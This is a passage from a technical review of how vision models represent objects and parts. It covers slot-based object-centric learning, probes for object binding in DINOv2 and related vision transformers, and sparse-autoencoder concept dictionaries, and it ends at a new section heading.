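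Some of the same researchers relaxed the assumption a year later in *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024), which allows objects to interact as long as the parts of one object interact in a more complex way. For example, moving the front half of a car without the back half would destroy the car, while a cylinder's reflection on a cube leaves the cube intact. They measure complexity by derivatives. Suppose *a* comes from one object and *b* from another. If a pixel's brightness is *a* + *b*, both objects affect the pixel but neither changes the other's effect, so the interaction is first-order. If the brightness is *a* × *b*, as with a lamp behind tinted glass, each changes the other's effect, so the interaction is second-order. The new theorems cover interactions between objects up to second order, and the 2023 theorem is the case with no interaction.

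The analyst now has to choose how much interaction to allow between objects, and this choice can change the number of objects. Suppose two lamps with nonlinear dimmers light the same wall, and their light adds up. The lamps form one object if objects can't share pixels, but they can be two if first-order interactions are allowed.

Longa and Henriques (2024), in *Unsupervised Object Detection with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove something more limited. Their network describes each object only by a position. If the network redraws the objects in the right places, each object appears in at least two places across the collection, and no picture contains two identical objects, then the learned positions are correct to within

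Δ = min(s_e/2 + s_o/2 − 1, s_d/2 − s_o/2 + Δ_G).

Here s_e and s_d are the widths of the areas that the encoder and decoder can process at once, s_o is the width of the object, and Δ_G is a random error from the blurred dot that the decoder uses to mark the object's position. With s_e = 9, s_d = 11 and s_o = 7 pixels, the limit is the smaller of 7 and 2 + Δ_G, or about 2 pixels. This guarantee assumes that an object is something with a position, and it doesn't cover where one part ends and another begins.

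Neither approach recovers nested parts. The rank test puts a hand, an arm and a person in one slot because they all share the person's position. Brady and colleagues leave part–whole hierarchies to future work.

### Slots in photographs

Photographs are much harder than synthetic scenes. DINOSAUR, a common method, uses Slot Attention to reconstruct the activations of a pretrained image network instead of the pixels. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) tested it with DINOv2 activations on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. The adjusted Rand index fell from 39.9% with seven slots to 20.3% with 35. The average IoU between each outlined object and its best-fitting mask also fell on COCO, from 28.0% to 22.9%, but it rose on another collection, PACO, from 18.2% to 23.1%. So the best number of slots depends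 on which outlines the researchers use for scoring, and a rough upper limit on that number is no longer enough.

They also built two models with separate slots for objects and parts. The first finds objects and then looks for parts inside each, and the second finds parts and then groups them into objects. PACO has outlines of parts as well as objects. Only 2.2% of the outlined parts matched a mask from the first model with an IoU of at least 0.5, and 1.7% matched one from the second. This cut-off is much stricter than Network Dissection's 0.04, but the coverage is still very low. The researchers could match both the part and its object for fewer than 1% of the outlined parts. In those cases, the model had assigned the part to the right object at least 96% of the time.

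Slots that match human outlines poorly may still follow some other sensible partition, and many of the masks did cover coherent regions. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) shows examples of a slot model trained on photographs finding meaningful regions in artworks. But grouping activations into slots did not make them more useful to a language model. When Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about photographs, accuracy was 49.3% with the original DINOv2 activations, 48.6% with the best set of slots and 47.5% with seven ordinary slots. The original activations also gave the best captions.

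The researchers give the example of a chair, which a model could treat as one object, as a back, a seat and legs, or as many small surfaces. Training a model to reconstruct its input favours none of these. They suggest that motion, among other signals, could help. Some models, such as SAVi, already use motion. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes SAVi as an extension of Slot Attention that predicts how the parts of a video image move. The rank test gives a reason to expect this to work, because a chair's seat and legs share a position and so move together, which a single photograph doesn't show. But motion would favour treating the chair as one object, and might leave the legs without slots of their own.

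## Vision transformers and the patches that belong to one object

Slot models have a separate place for each object by design, but vision transformers such as DINOv2 and CLIP do not. A vision transformer cuts every picture into a grid of equal squares, called *patches*, and computes a list of activations, or *embedding*, for each one. A picture of 518 by 518 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, gives 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches. The grid is the same whatever the picture shows, so a car might cover 200 patches, and a patch at its edge contains some car and some road.

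Patches exchange information through *attention*. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value for every patch. The better one patch's query matches another patch's key, the more of the second patch's value the first receives. The rest of the network processes each patch separately. So if the network treats the car as one thing, the relationships between the embeddings of the car's patches must reflect that. *Object binding* means representing which pieces of an input belong to the same object.

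DINOv2 also computes one summary embedding for the whole picture, but this summary contains much less information about objects than the patches do. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, showed DINOv2 pictures of 18 coloured shapes and trained probes to tell which combinations of colour and shape were present. They estimated that the summary contained 48.5% of this information and the patches together contained 92.2%.

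### A probe for "same object"

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. For patches with embeddings x and y, it computes

IsSameObject(x, y) = σ(xᵀWy + b).

Here W is a square table of learned weights and b is a learned number. W is symmetric so that the order of the patches doesn't matter. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. The probe is *quadratic* because it multiplies activations of one patch by activations of the other.

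Suppose one activation is 1 for every patch of the left car and −1 for every patch of the right car. The product of two patches' activations is 1 if they belong to the same car and −1 if they don't. A linear probe would add a score for each patch. With a weight of w, the total is 2w for two patches of the left car, −2w for two of the right car, and 0 for one of each. No threshold puts 2w and −2w on one side and 0 on the other, so the linear probe fails, just as one failed to pick out circles from colour and remainder.

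The labels came from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes how it was made. A single expert outlined everything in it, so "same object" here means what that person outlined as one object. In ADE20K, an object is a thing with a well-defined shape, and a part is a component of an object with some functional meaning, so a rim is part of a wheel and a wheel is part of a car. When the expert relabeled 61 pictures six months later, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. Two other annotators disagreed with the expert on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels in a smaller sample, and the one who disagreed less differed mostly by leaving objects out.

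Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so a probe that labelled every pair "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The quadratic probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large. A simple threshold on the distance between two embeddings reached 77.2%, so part of the gain doesn't need the quadratic probe. Li and colleagues also tried four other kinds of probe, and the quadratic probe outperformed them all from the middle layers onwards.

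| Other probe | How it compares two patches | What its lower accuracy counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds a score for each patch | Separate facts about each patch being enough |
| Diagonal quadratic | Multiplies each activation only by its counterpart in the other patch | A few dedicated activations carrying the signal |
| Object class | Predicts a class for each patch and checks that they agree | The signal being nothing more than "car" or "dog" |
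| Object identity | Assigns each patch to a numbered object and checks that the numbers agree | Each patch carrying a definite object number |

The last comparison is the weakest because the identity probe could assign only ten object numbers, while ADE20K pictures contain 19.5 objects on average. This limit may partly explain the probe's lower accuracy.

Li and colleagues also made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers, it mostly separated the individual cars. In the late layers, it treated all the cars as the same object, and the network's information about each patch's position became less precise. This fits with a short proof in the paper that only position can distinguish two identical patches in the same picture.

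### How training affects the signal

Li and colleagues got quite different results from networks with similar designs but different training. DINOv2 is trained to produce consistent features for different crops of a picture, CLIP to match pictures with captions, and a masked autoencoder (MAE) to fill in hidden patches. The probe reached only 76.3% on the MAE. They concluded that networks acquire object binding through particular kinds of training, and suggested that DINOv2's training encourages features that stay the same across views of an object.

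Two later studies measured binding in other ways. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to tell from two last-layer embeddings whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) tested attention heads directly, without training a probe. Both patches in each pair lay on objects of the same category, and the same-object and different-object pairs were matched for the distance and direction between patches. The researchers used labels on 102 pictures to choose the best head in each network, then tested it on 101 others. They measured the *AUC*, the chance that a same-object pair scores higher than a different-object pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

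| Training | Accuracy in Li and colleagues | Accuracy in Adeli and colleagues | AUC of attention in *Objects as Addresses* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 89.0% | 0.80 |
| Labelled categories | 84.2% | 70.6% and 72.2% | 0.65 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | not tested | 0.78 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 80.7% | 0.81 |

DINOv2 does well on all three measures. The MAE comes last on the first, the quadratic probe, but it beats the networks trained on labelled categories on the second and has the highest AUC on the third. The information it needs to keep objects apart therefore seems to be in its attention heads, in a form that the probe can't easily recover from the embeddings. The choice of layer may also explain some of the disagreement about networks trained on labelled categories, since Li and colleagues found their best result 39% of the way through the network and Adeli and colleagues used only the last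 layer.

An experiment by Adeli and colleagues gives more direct evidence that training matters. They took four networks trained on labelled categories and trained them further so that the similarities between their patches matched those in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The networks' accuracy on the dot task rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points.

### Whether the network uses the signal

Li and colleagues tested whether DINOv2 uses the information that the probe reads. At layer 18, where the probe worked best, they extracted the part of each embedding that the probe relies on and shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. They then retrained a simple model to outline classes and individual objects from the network's final embeddings. The average IoU fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for classes and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. The network's loss on its own training task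 also rose from 0.618 to 0.675.

Li and colleagues also tried the opposite, using the human outlines to give every patch of an object the average of that object's extracted parts. This raised the score for individual objects to 37.0% and left the score for classes about the same. So the extracted part probably helps to distinguish individual objects, but it may well contain other information that shuffling would also destroy. They acknowledge that they assumed a clean split between binding and other features, and that they have not shown that binding causes better performance.

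Their evidence about attention is weaker, because they did not measure how the shuffling affected attention. They compared the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next and found correlations of 0.16 and 0.20 in the middle layers. *Objects as Addresses* reports an intervention on attention. In 215 photographs of several people, the researchers took a patch on person A and replaced the part of its query that selects a region of the picture with the same part from a patch on person B. They then measured the patch's attention to B minus its attention to A. In the chosen DINOv2 head, this difference rose from −0.50 to +0.22, while an unrelated change of the same size left it at −0.49. Later heads still attended more to person A, so the edit controlled where one head attended but did not reassign the patch to person B throughout the network.

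### How the signal changes with distance

Two patches chosen at random from the same object are usually close together, so a probe could do well by classifying nearby patches as the same object. An accuracy of 90% therefore doesn't establish what the probe has found. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) looked only at pairs from the same object and measured how the probe's answer changed with the distance between them. The table gives the average probability the probe assigned to "same object" at an early layer of DINOv3, for objects of four sizes. Distances and sizes are in patches.

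| Distance apart | Size 8–16 | Size 16–32 | Size 32–64 | Size 64 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | – | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The probability starts at 0.74 for every object size, falls to about 0.6 when the patches are 6 to 10 apart, and then declines more slowly. The final rise to 0.62 for objects of 16 to 32 patches is probably noise, because few pairs are that far apart. The probabilities are similar for objects of very different sizes, so distance matters much more than size.

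Singal fitted the decline with the curve

P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance, a is the size of the part that fades, λ sets how quickly it fades, and c is the level that remains. On the COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The fading part therefore shrinks to 37% of its full size at 5.5 patches, 14% at 11 and 5% at 16.5, where c is nearly all that is left. The decline also appeared with two other kinds of probe and in CLIP. Its size varied a good deal, though. Between near and far pairs in DINOv3, the probability fell by 0.19 with one probe and 0.44 with another.

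Large objects have more distant pairs, so the probe does worse on them. It correctly joined 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of 2 to 4 patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more. (These figures can be higher than the probabilities in the table because a pair counts as correct whenever its probability passes a cut-off.)

The probe was also less reliable at separating two objects of the same class, such as two cars, than at separating objects of different classes, such as a car and a dog. The difference was 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3, and it stayed between 12 and 14 points when Singal compared only pairs at similar distances or objects of similar size. A simple measure of similarity between embeddings gave a difference of only 4.8 to 6 points. The probe's difference was largest for small objects. On COCO, it was 27.8 points for objects of fewer than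 24 patches, compared with 10.5 overall.

Singal attributes the constant c to class, which would mean that the probe joins distant patches of a car because both look like car. That's plausible, but the curve alone can't show it, because two patches of one object always share a class. Class would be enough to explain c if the probe joined distant patches of two different cars as often as distant patches of one car, but if it joined them less often, distant patches would have to carry some information about the individual car.

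### Objects, or nearby patches of the same class

These results are consistent with two interpretations. DINOv2 may represent roughly the objects that a person would outline, which the probes recover imperfectly. Or, as Singal argues, it may represent local coherence, together with a weaker similarity between things of the same class. Most objects in photographs are compact and many of their neighbours belong to other classes, so local coherence and class similarity would usually group the same patches as a human outline.

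The decline with distance doesn't show whether the embeddings represent whole objects. Adeli and colleagues gave their dot task to 72 people, who were slower to recognise that two dots lay on the same object when the dots were farther apart. Distance made little difference when the dots lay on different objects. People see whole objects, so a distance effect doesn't rule out representing them. Some of the decline could also come from the labels. Nearby patches usually belong to the same object, so a probe trained on human outlines can improve its accuracy by using distance when the embeddings leave some doubt.

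The tests in *Objects as Addresses* count against the simplest version of Singal's reading, because some heads told individuals apart even though all the pairs had matching categories and distances. The researchers also recorded the average position each patch attended to. In DINOv2, this position distinguished two different body parts of one person from the same parts of two people with an AUC of 0.935. When the researchers pasted two identical zebras into a picture and moved one, the average position shifted by 4.7 patches for the moved zebra and by about 1 for the other.

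Local coherence could still involve more than distance. A person's head and torso usually form one connected region, while there is a border between two people. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained quadratic probes on pictures of two identical blobs, then scrambled the patches so that the outlines no longer joined up. Accuracy generally fell but stayed far above chance, so the probes relied on both continuous outlines and other cues, such as nearness. Switching off attention heads that follow continuous outlines often reduced accuracy more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones.

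The evidence so far suggests that some heads in DINOv2 keep individuals apart, but that the embeddings mix this information with nearness and class. It is less clear whether those individuals are objects or connected regions. When a tree hides the middle of a deer, for instance, the visible deer is one object but two connected regions. Li and colleagues show a picture in which their probe correctly joins separate regions of one deer, but that is a single example from a probe trained on human outlines.

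### Parts, wholes and the labels

Singal also used ADE20K's part outlines to compare a patch on a part, such as a handle, with a patch on the object it belongs to, such as a mug. The probe classified these two patches as belonging to the same object as often as it did two patches within the whole, and much more often than it did patches of unrelated objects. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. Singal concluded that the network groups a part with its whole rather than treating it as a separate object.

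The probe's training labels may explain this result. A handle lies inside the outline of its mug, so the labels count a handle patch and a mug patch as the same object. Any probe that had learned its task would join them, even if the embeddings also distinguished handles from the rest of the mug. The probe tests only whether two patches belong together, and Quine's linguist went wrong by relying on the same question.

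A better test would train a second probe on part outlines. ADE20K's 2,000 validation pictures have complete part outlines, but most of its training pictures don't. The second probe would have the same form and use the same embeddings, but its labels would count two patches on a mug's handle as the same, and a patch on the handle and one elsewhere on the mug as different. A third probe would be trained on objects cut along random lines into pieces about the size of their parts. All three probes would need pairs of patches the same distances apart.

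If the part probe did about as well as the object probe, and both did much better than the probe for arbitrary pieces, the embeddings would contain both partitions, and the grouping of parts into wholes would reflect the choice of labels. If the part probe did no better than the arbitrary one, the embeddings would favour whole objects, as Singal's conclusion requires. If all three did well, a quadratic probe could learn almost any division of an object, and its success on human outlines would be much weaker evidence that the network represents objects. To test whether the network represents whole objects or only local coherence, one could also compare pairs of patches on either side of a part's border with pairs on either side of an object's border, choosing borders with equally strong contrast. The scores should be similar if the network represents only local coherence, but a network that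 represents whole objects should separate the patches more clearly at the object's border.

Some results suggest that the part probe would do fairly well. In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) divided pictures of birds into small regions along edges in the image, then clustered the regions by their DINOv2 embeddings, without training on part labels. Agreement with human part labels, measured by the adjusted Rand index, rose from 23% with four clusters to 38% with eight and 46% with sixteen. The analyst chose the number of clusters, and each cluster collects similar parts from many birds. In a picture of two birds, such clusters would not separate one bird from the other, since both left wings could fall in the same cluster.

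By contrast, *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) argues in its introduction that ordinary vision transformers never group their patches into regions and have "no representational commitment to parts". This is compatible with the bird results if commitment means that the network itself uses the groups, because clustering shows only that an analyst can find them.

*DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv2 "fails at object discovery" with TokenCut, a method that groups patches by similarity without labels, partly because of artefacts in DINOv2's embeddings. DINOv3 did well with the same method. In *Objects as Addresses*, clustering DINOv2's final embeddings gave an adjusted Rand index of 29% on pictures with several objects of the same category, while clustering the region-selecting part of one head's queries gave 62%. The researchers had used labels to choose that head for separating individual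 objects. A similar search might also find heads that separate parts.

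## A dictionary of 32,000 visual concepts in DINOv2

The "same object" probe was limited to objects that somebody had outlined. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied DINOv2 with a dictionary instead. Neither DINOv2 nor the dictionary was trained on labels, so human categories entered mainly through the choice of pictures. The dictionary was trained on 1.4 million photographs from ImageNet, many of which show a single animal or artefact.

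Their version of DINOv2 cuts each picture into 16 × 16 = 256 patches and computes an embedding of 768 activations for each patch. It also computes the summary embedding and four *registers*, extra embeddings that belong to no patch. The dictionary has 32,000 entries, or about 42 for each of the 768 activations, and rebuilds each embedding from eight of them. The rebuilt embeddings account for more than 88% of the variance in the originals.

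### Keeping entries close to real activations

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can place a dictionary entry anywhere in activation space, including in directions that no image produces. Partly for this reason, two dictionaries trained on the same activations can differ substantially. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) paired the entries of such dictionaries as well as they could and measured how similar the directions in each pair were, with 1 meaning identical. On DINOv2, the average was 0.54 for TopK, a common autoencoder that keeps only the *k* strongest entries for each input.

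To address this, the researchers required every entry to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the activations. If the activations were (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the hull would be the triangle with those corners. An entry at (1, 1) would be allowed, because it is half of the first point plus a quarter of each of the others, but an entry at (3, 3) would not. Hundreds of millions of activations are too many to average over, so the researchers used 128,000 cluster centres instead for the 32,000-entry dictionary. A version that lets entries fall slightly outside the hull raised the agreement to 0.93 and explained 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5% for TopK.

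Agreement between runs doesn't show that a dictionary is right. An older method that also builds its entries from the data got the same score, 0.93, but explained only 55% of the variance. The published code starts each entry at a cluster centre, so runs that share those centres would agree partly because they began in the same place.

A test with known objects is more persuasive. The researchers made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from 9 to 20 kinds, and gave the dictionary one entry per kind. The best entry for each kind correctly indicated whether that kind was present 94% of the time with the relaxed constraint and 81% of the time with TopK. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of kinds, so TopK did rather badly. However, the researchers could choose the right number of entries because they knew the number of kinds, which nobody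 knows for photographs.

### How the researchers measured importance for a task

Fel and colleagues then asked which entries matter for classifying pictures, for labelling regions (segmentation) and for estimating depth. For each task they used a linear model that reads DINOv2's embeddings. Such a model multiplies an embedding by a list of weights *w* to get a score. Since the embedding is roughly a sum of entries dᵢ with strengths zᵢ, the score splits into one term per entry:

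score ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ (dᵢ · w), and importance of entry i = average(zᵢ) × (dᵢ · w).

If an entry has an average strength of 0.2 and the match between its direction and the weights for "rabbit" is 3, it adds an average of 0.6 to the rabbit score. Averaging over all patches favours widespread entries. An entry with strength 1 on 200 of the 256 patches and 0 on the rest averages 0.78, while an entry for ears with strength 1 on only ten patches averages 0.04.

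Classification used more of the dictionary than segmentation did, and segmentation used more than depth estimation. The researchers think this is because a classifier has more outputs. As with any probe, the results don't show which entries DINOv2 itself relies on.

### Entries that are active everywhere except on the object

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important entries was active over much of the picture but not on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" entries. A method like Network Dissection would probably have labelled one of them "grass" or "floor".

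To find out what activates such an entry, the researchers hid random portions of a picture in thousands of ways and recorded the entry's activation each time. They scored each location by the average activation when that location was visible. The animal scored highest, even though the entry was active elsewhere, and hiding the animal eliminated the activation.

This counts against the idea that the entry stands for a part of the scene. A lawn is still there when the rabbit is hidden, so an entry for lawns should stay active.

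Fel and colleagues read the entry as a kind of negation, "not the object, but the object exists". They suggest that a network could benefit from spreading evidence about an animal over the whole picture, for instance when something hides part of the animal. That would explain why such a signal exists, but the signal would be just as useful without the negation.

The gap on the animal could also come from the dictionary. Attention can carry the information that a picture contains a rabbit to every patch, including those on the rabbit. But the dictionary uses only eight entries per patch, and on the rabbit, entries for ears, fur and paws might fill all eight places. The entry for "this picture contains a rabbit" would then be active only in the background, even though the information was present in every patch. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou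 and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fault, in which an entry's map has holes inside the object it should cover. The hole in an "Elsewhere" map is more regular because it covers the whole animal.

The masking test can't separate negation from crowding out, because both make the entry depend on the animal. A better test would measure how strongly the embeddings on the rabbit point along the entry's direction before the dictionary selects its active entries. A strength similar to that on the lawn would suggest that the dictionary caused the hole. A much lower strength would favour negation, provided that overlap with other entries didn't cause the difference. Another test would be to train dictionaries with more active entries per patch and see whether the hole fills in. For now, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that DINOv2's background patches carry information about an animal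 elsewhere in the picture.

### Borders and depth

The 50 most important entries for segmentation all followed the borders of objects. They responded to different things, such as animal ears, the edges of towers or the spines of sea urchins, but their directions were unusually similar. A list of objects and parts would leave out borders, which are neither in the usual sense. However, the measure of importance came from a model trained to reproduce segmentation labels, which change at borders, so it would naturally pick out such entries.

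For depth, Fel and colleagues took the 100 most important entries and recorded how each one reacted to five changes to the picture. Three groups emerged:

| Group | Changes that affected it most | Likely cue |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Warping the picture; keeping only fine detail | Lines that converge with distance |
| Shadow | A local filter that suppresses shadows | Cast shadows and gradual shading |
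| Texture | Blurring; the same local filter | Sudden changes in the amount of detail |

Vision scientists already knew all three as depth cues that people can use with one eye. Their presence in a network trained without depth labels is striking, but the researchers chose the five changes with such cues in mind. An entry for an unfamiliar cue might have responded to none of the changes or to several, and many entries did show mixed responses.

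Hundreds of other entries were active only on the registers and seemed to follow properties of the whole picture, such as lighting or motion blur. Three more were weakly active across the entire data set and marked the left, right and bottom of the picture.

### Concepts as regions

The dictionary is based on the assumption that each embedding combines a few nearly independent directions. The three position entries fit this assumption badly, as did pairs of entries that pointed in almost opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. Fel and colleagues proposed an alternative, the *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis*. It draws on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who described concepts as convex regions, in which anything between two members of a category is also a member.

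On this hypothesis, a network has several groups of typical examples, or *archetypes*. One group might contain animals, another colours and another textures. For each of a few groups, the network takes a weighted average of the archetypes, then adds the averages together:

x = Σ_g Σ_j z_gj a_gj, with z_gj ≥ 0 and Σ_j z_gj = 1 in every group g that is in use.

Here a_gj is archetype j of group g, and z_gj is its weight. "Rabbit" would then be the region near the rabbit archetype instead of a direction that continues forever. This could explain why pushing activations further along a direction eventually stops strengthening the intended concept.

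Attention produces sums of this form. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of the patches' values, with positive weights that add up to one, and the network adds the heads' outputs. But the values change with each picture, while the hypothesis requires archetypes that stay the same across pictures. The proof also leaves out the nonlinear step that follows attention in each layer.

Suppose embeddings have only two activations. The animal group has archetypes at (−2, 0) for cat and (2, 0) for rabbit, and the colour group has them at (0, −1) for white and (0, 1) for brown. A brown rabbit is at (2, 1), and all possible mixtures fill a rectangle four units wide and two high. This shape is the *Minkowski sum* of the two groups. Someone who saw only the rectangle could not tell whether its width came from one group with archetypes four units apart, or from two groups with archetypes one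 and three units apart. Fel and colleagues use a rectangle to show that even a simple shape has infinitely many decompositions.

The alternatives can differ more deeply. For example, the two sets of archetypes below fill exactly the same hexagon, with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1).

| Decomposition | Archetypes in each group |
|---|---|
| Two groups of three | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) |
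| | (0, 0), (−1, 0), (0, −1) |
| Three groups of two | (−½, 0), (½, 0) |
| | (0, −½), (0, ½) |
| | (−½, ½), (½, −½) |

The corner (1, 0), for example, is (1, 0) + (0, 0) in the first decomposition and (½, 0) + (0, ½) + (½, −½) in the second. More pictures would only add points within the same hexagon. How often each point occurs might favour one decomposition, but only with further assumptions about how the network mixes archetypes. Even knowing the right groups wouldn't determine every mixture, since the two groups of three can produce (0, 0) as (0, 0) + (0, 0) or as (1, 0) + (−1, 0).

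The activations of one layer are therefore not enough to identify the pieces. Fel and colleagues suggest also using attention weights and earlier layers, because these record which averages the network took.

Their evidence for the hypothesis is preliminary, as they acknowledge. A straight line between two embeddings soon leaves the region of real embeddings, while a path of short steps between neighbouring embeddings stays inside it. Ten archetypes per picture rebuilt the embeddings at least as well as a sparse autoencoder, and the archetypes fell into groups that tended to be active together. But the comparison with the autoencoder is uneven, because it is easier to rebuild embeddings with archetypes fitted to one picture than with a dictionary shared by all pictures. The researchers add that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

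### What each kind of dictionary can find

If concepts are regions, a dictionary of directions may describe them badly, and its output may not show this. Hindupur and colleagues identified assumptions in common sparse autoencoders, and these assumptions follow from where a single entry can be active.

| Autoencoder | Where an entry can be active | Concepts that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from all others |
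| TopK | Where it is among the *k* strongest entries | Those that differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a chosen point, relative to other such points | Those that lie some distance apart |

SpaDE is their own design. They compared all four on clusters of points in a plane, where each cluster represented a concept. Some clusters lay far enough from the origin that a straight line could separate each one from the rest. Others lay closer in, and any line that cut off one of these also cut off points from other clusters.

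The researchers scored each entry with F1 = 2pr/(p + r), where *p* is the share of the entry's active points that belong to the concept and *r* is the share of the concept's points on which the entry is active. The best ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored 1 for an outer cluster but at most 0.5 for an inner one. An entry that covers three clusters of equal size would score exactly 0.5 for each, since *p* is 1/3 and *r* is 1. TopK did fairly poorly on both clusters, while SpaDE scored 1 on both. The inner cluster was as real as the outer one and visible in the plot, but ReLU and JumpReLU could not give it an entry of its own.

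A second experiment used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variance within a cluster only when *k* was larger than that cluster's number of dimensions. With *k* set to 8, it reached 80% only for the six-dimensional cluster. The 32,000-entry dictionary also uses eight entries per patch, but its variant of TopK applies this limit across a batch, so a complicated patch can use more than eight, which probably makes the problem milder. Keeping entries inside the convex hull does not remove the problem, because that constraint does not control where the entries are active.

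Hindupur and colleagues also trained small dictionaries on DINOv2's activations for ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's entries matched single classes best, with perfect scores for four classes, including French horns and gas pumps. They don't recommend SpaDE for every purpose. It assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can split one concept into many special cases.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders also ignore which patches are neighbours. Mencattini and colleagues point out that shuffling the patches of a picture would leave the training objective unchanged, although neighbouring patches usually show the same thing. Their alternative adds a penalty when neighbours use different entries, and keeps a second set of entries for local detail such as edges. For each class in ADE20K, the data set with outlined objects, they compared the best entry with a probe trained on that class. With TopK dictionaries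 of DINOv2, their method raised the best entries from 57.5% to 65.4% of the probe's score. Reconstruction got worse, mainly for fine detail.

The new method favours compact regions, and human outlines mostly enclose compact regions, so some improvement on this measure was to be expected. The method also recovered concepts better in 288 of 300 comparisons on artificial data with known concepts, although the researchers had built those concepts to extend over neighbouring patches. Retraining the DINOv2 dictionary with this method would be a useful but not decisive further test of the "Elsewhere" entries, because the method penalises an animal-sized hole only along its outline.

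### Comparing unlabelled concepts with a taxonomy

Researchers can also compare a dictionary with human categories after training it. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) did this with the taxonomy behind ImageNet, in which a Pembroke corgi is a corgi and a corgi is a dog. They trained a dictionary on DINOv2's summary embedding at each of 40 layers and recorded which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes activated each entry. For each entry, they found the smallest category in the taxonomy that contained all those classes. The entry's *coverage* is the share of that category's classes that activate it.

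Ninety entries at layer 36 were active for more than one class and had a coverage of 1, meaning they matched a higher category exactly. These categories included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. DINOv2 was trained without the taxonomy, so the matches are evidence that it groups some things as people do. However, the 90 entries are less than 1% of the 12,288, and small categories like whales, of which ImageNet has only two kinds, are easy to match.

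Low coverage is harder to interpret, because a sensible group can cut across ImageNet's taxonomy. An entry might be active for both kinds of whale and for submarines, which could be grouped as "large dark thing in the sea". The smallest category that contains all three is something like "physical object", which covers most of ImageNet, so the entry's coverage is close to zero. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that a single odd class can lower the score of an otherwise coherent entry, and that ImageNet's taxonomy is only one way to organise what pictures show.

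### Parts found without part labels

In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) designed a method specifically to find parts. It compares each location in a picture with 1,024 learned prototypes, keeps the 16 prototypes that fit the picture best, and assigns every location to exactly one of them. A separate code describes how each part differs from its prototype, such as what type of wheel it is. A small network then predicts DINOv2's summary embedding from this description alone. Training uses no class or part labels, but it rewards coherent regions that move with the picture when the researchers transform it.

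The researchers compared the concepts with PartImageNet, a collection of photographs with outlines of 40 kinds of part. After they matched each concept to a part, the average overlap (IoU) was 35.9%, compared with 24.8% for a TopK dictionary of the same DINOv2 activations and 33.7% for the best other method that used no labels. They also took outlined parts and, for each one, searched other pictures for the region with the most similar mix of concepts. The closest match showed the same kind of part 79.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the TopK dictionary. In a study with 120 people, participants who had seen examples of a concept picked the right region out of four 69% of the time (chance was 25%).

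These results are partial evidence that DINOv2's embeddings distinguish parts as well as whole objects, because a method without part labels can use the embeddings to find regions that roughly match human parts. The description also kept most of the information a classifier needs, giving 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet compared with 83.4% for DINOv2's own summary.

But Pardyl and colleagues built much of their idea of a part into the method, including that parts are coherent, that a picture has at most 16 of them, and that each location has only one concept. The method can therefore assign a patch on a mug's handle to "handle" or "mug", but not both, even if the embedding contains both. An "Elsewhere" concept could appear only where the method chose it over the concepts for lawn or floor. A dictionary that allows eight entries per patch can record such concepts together, which may partly explain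 why its entries match human parts less well.

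## Language model dictionaries of different sizes

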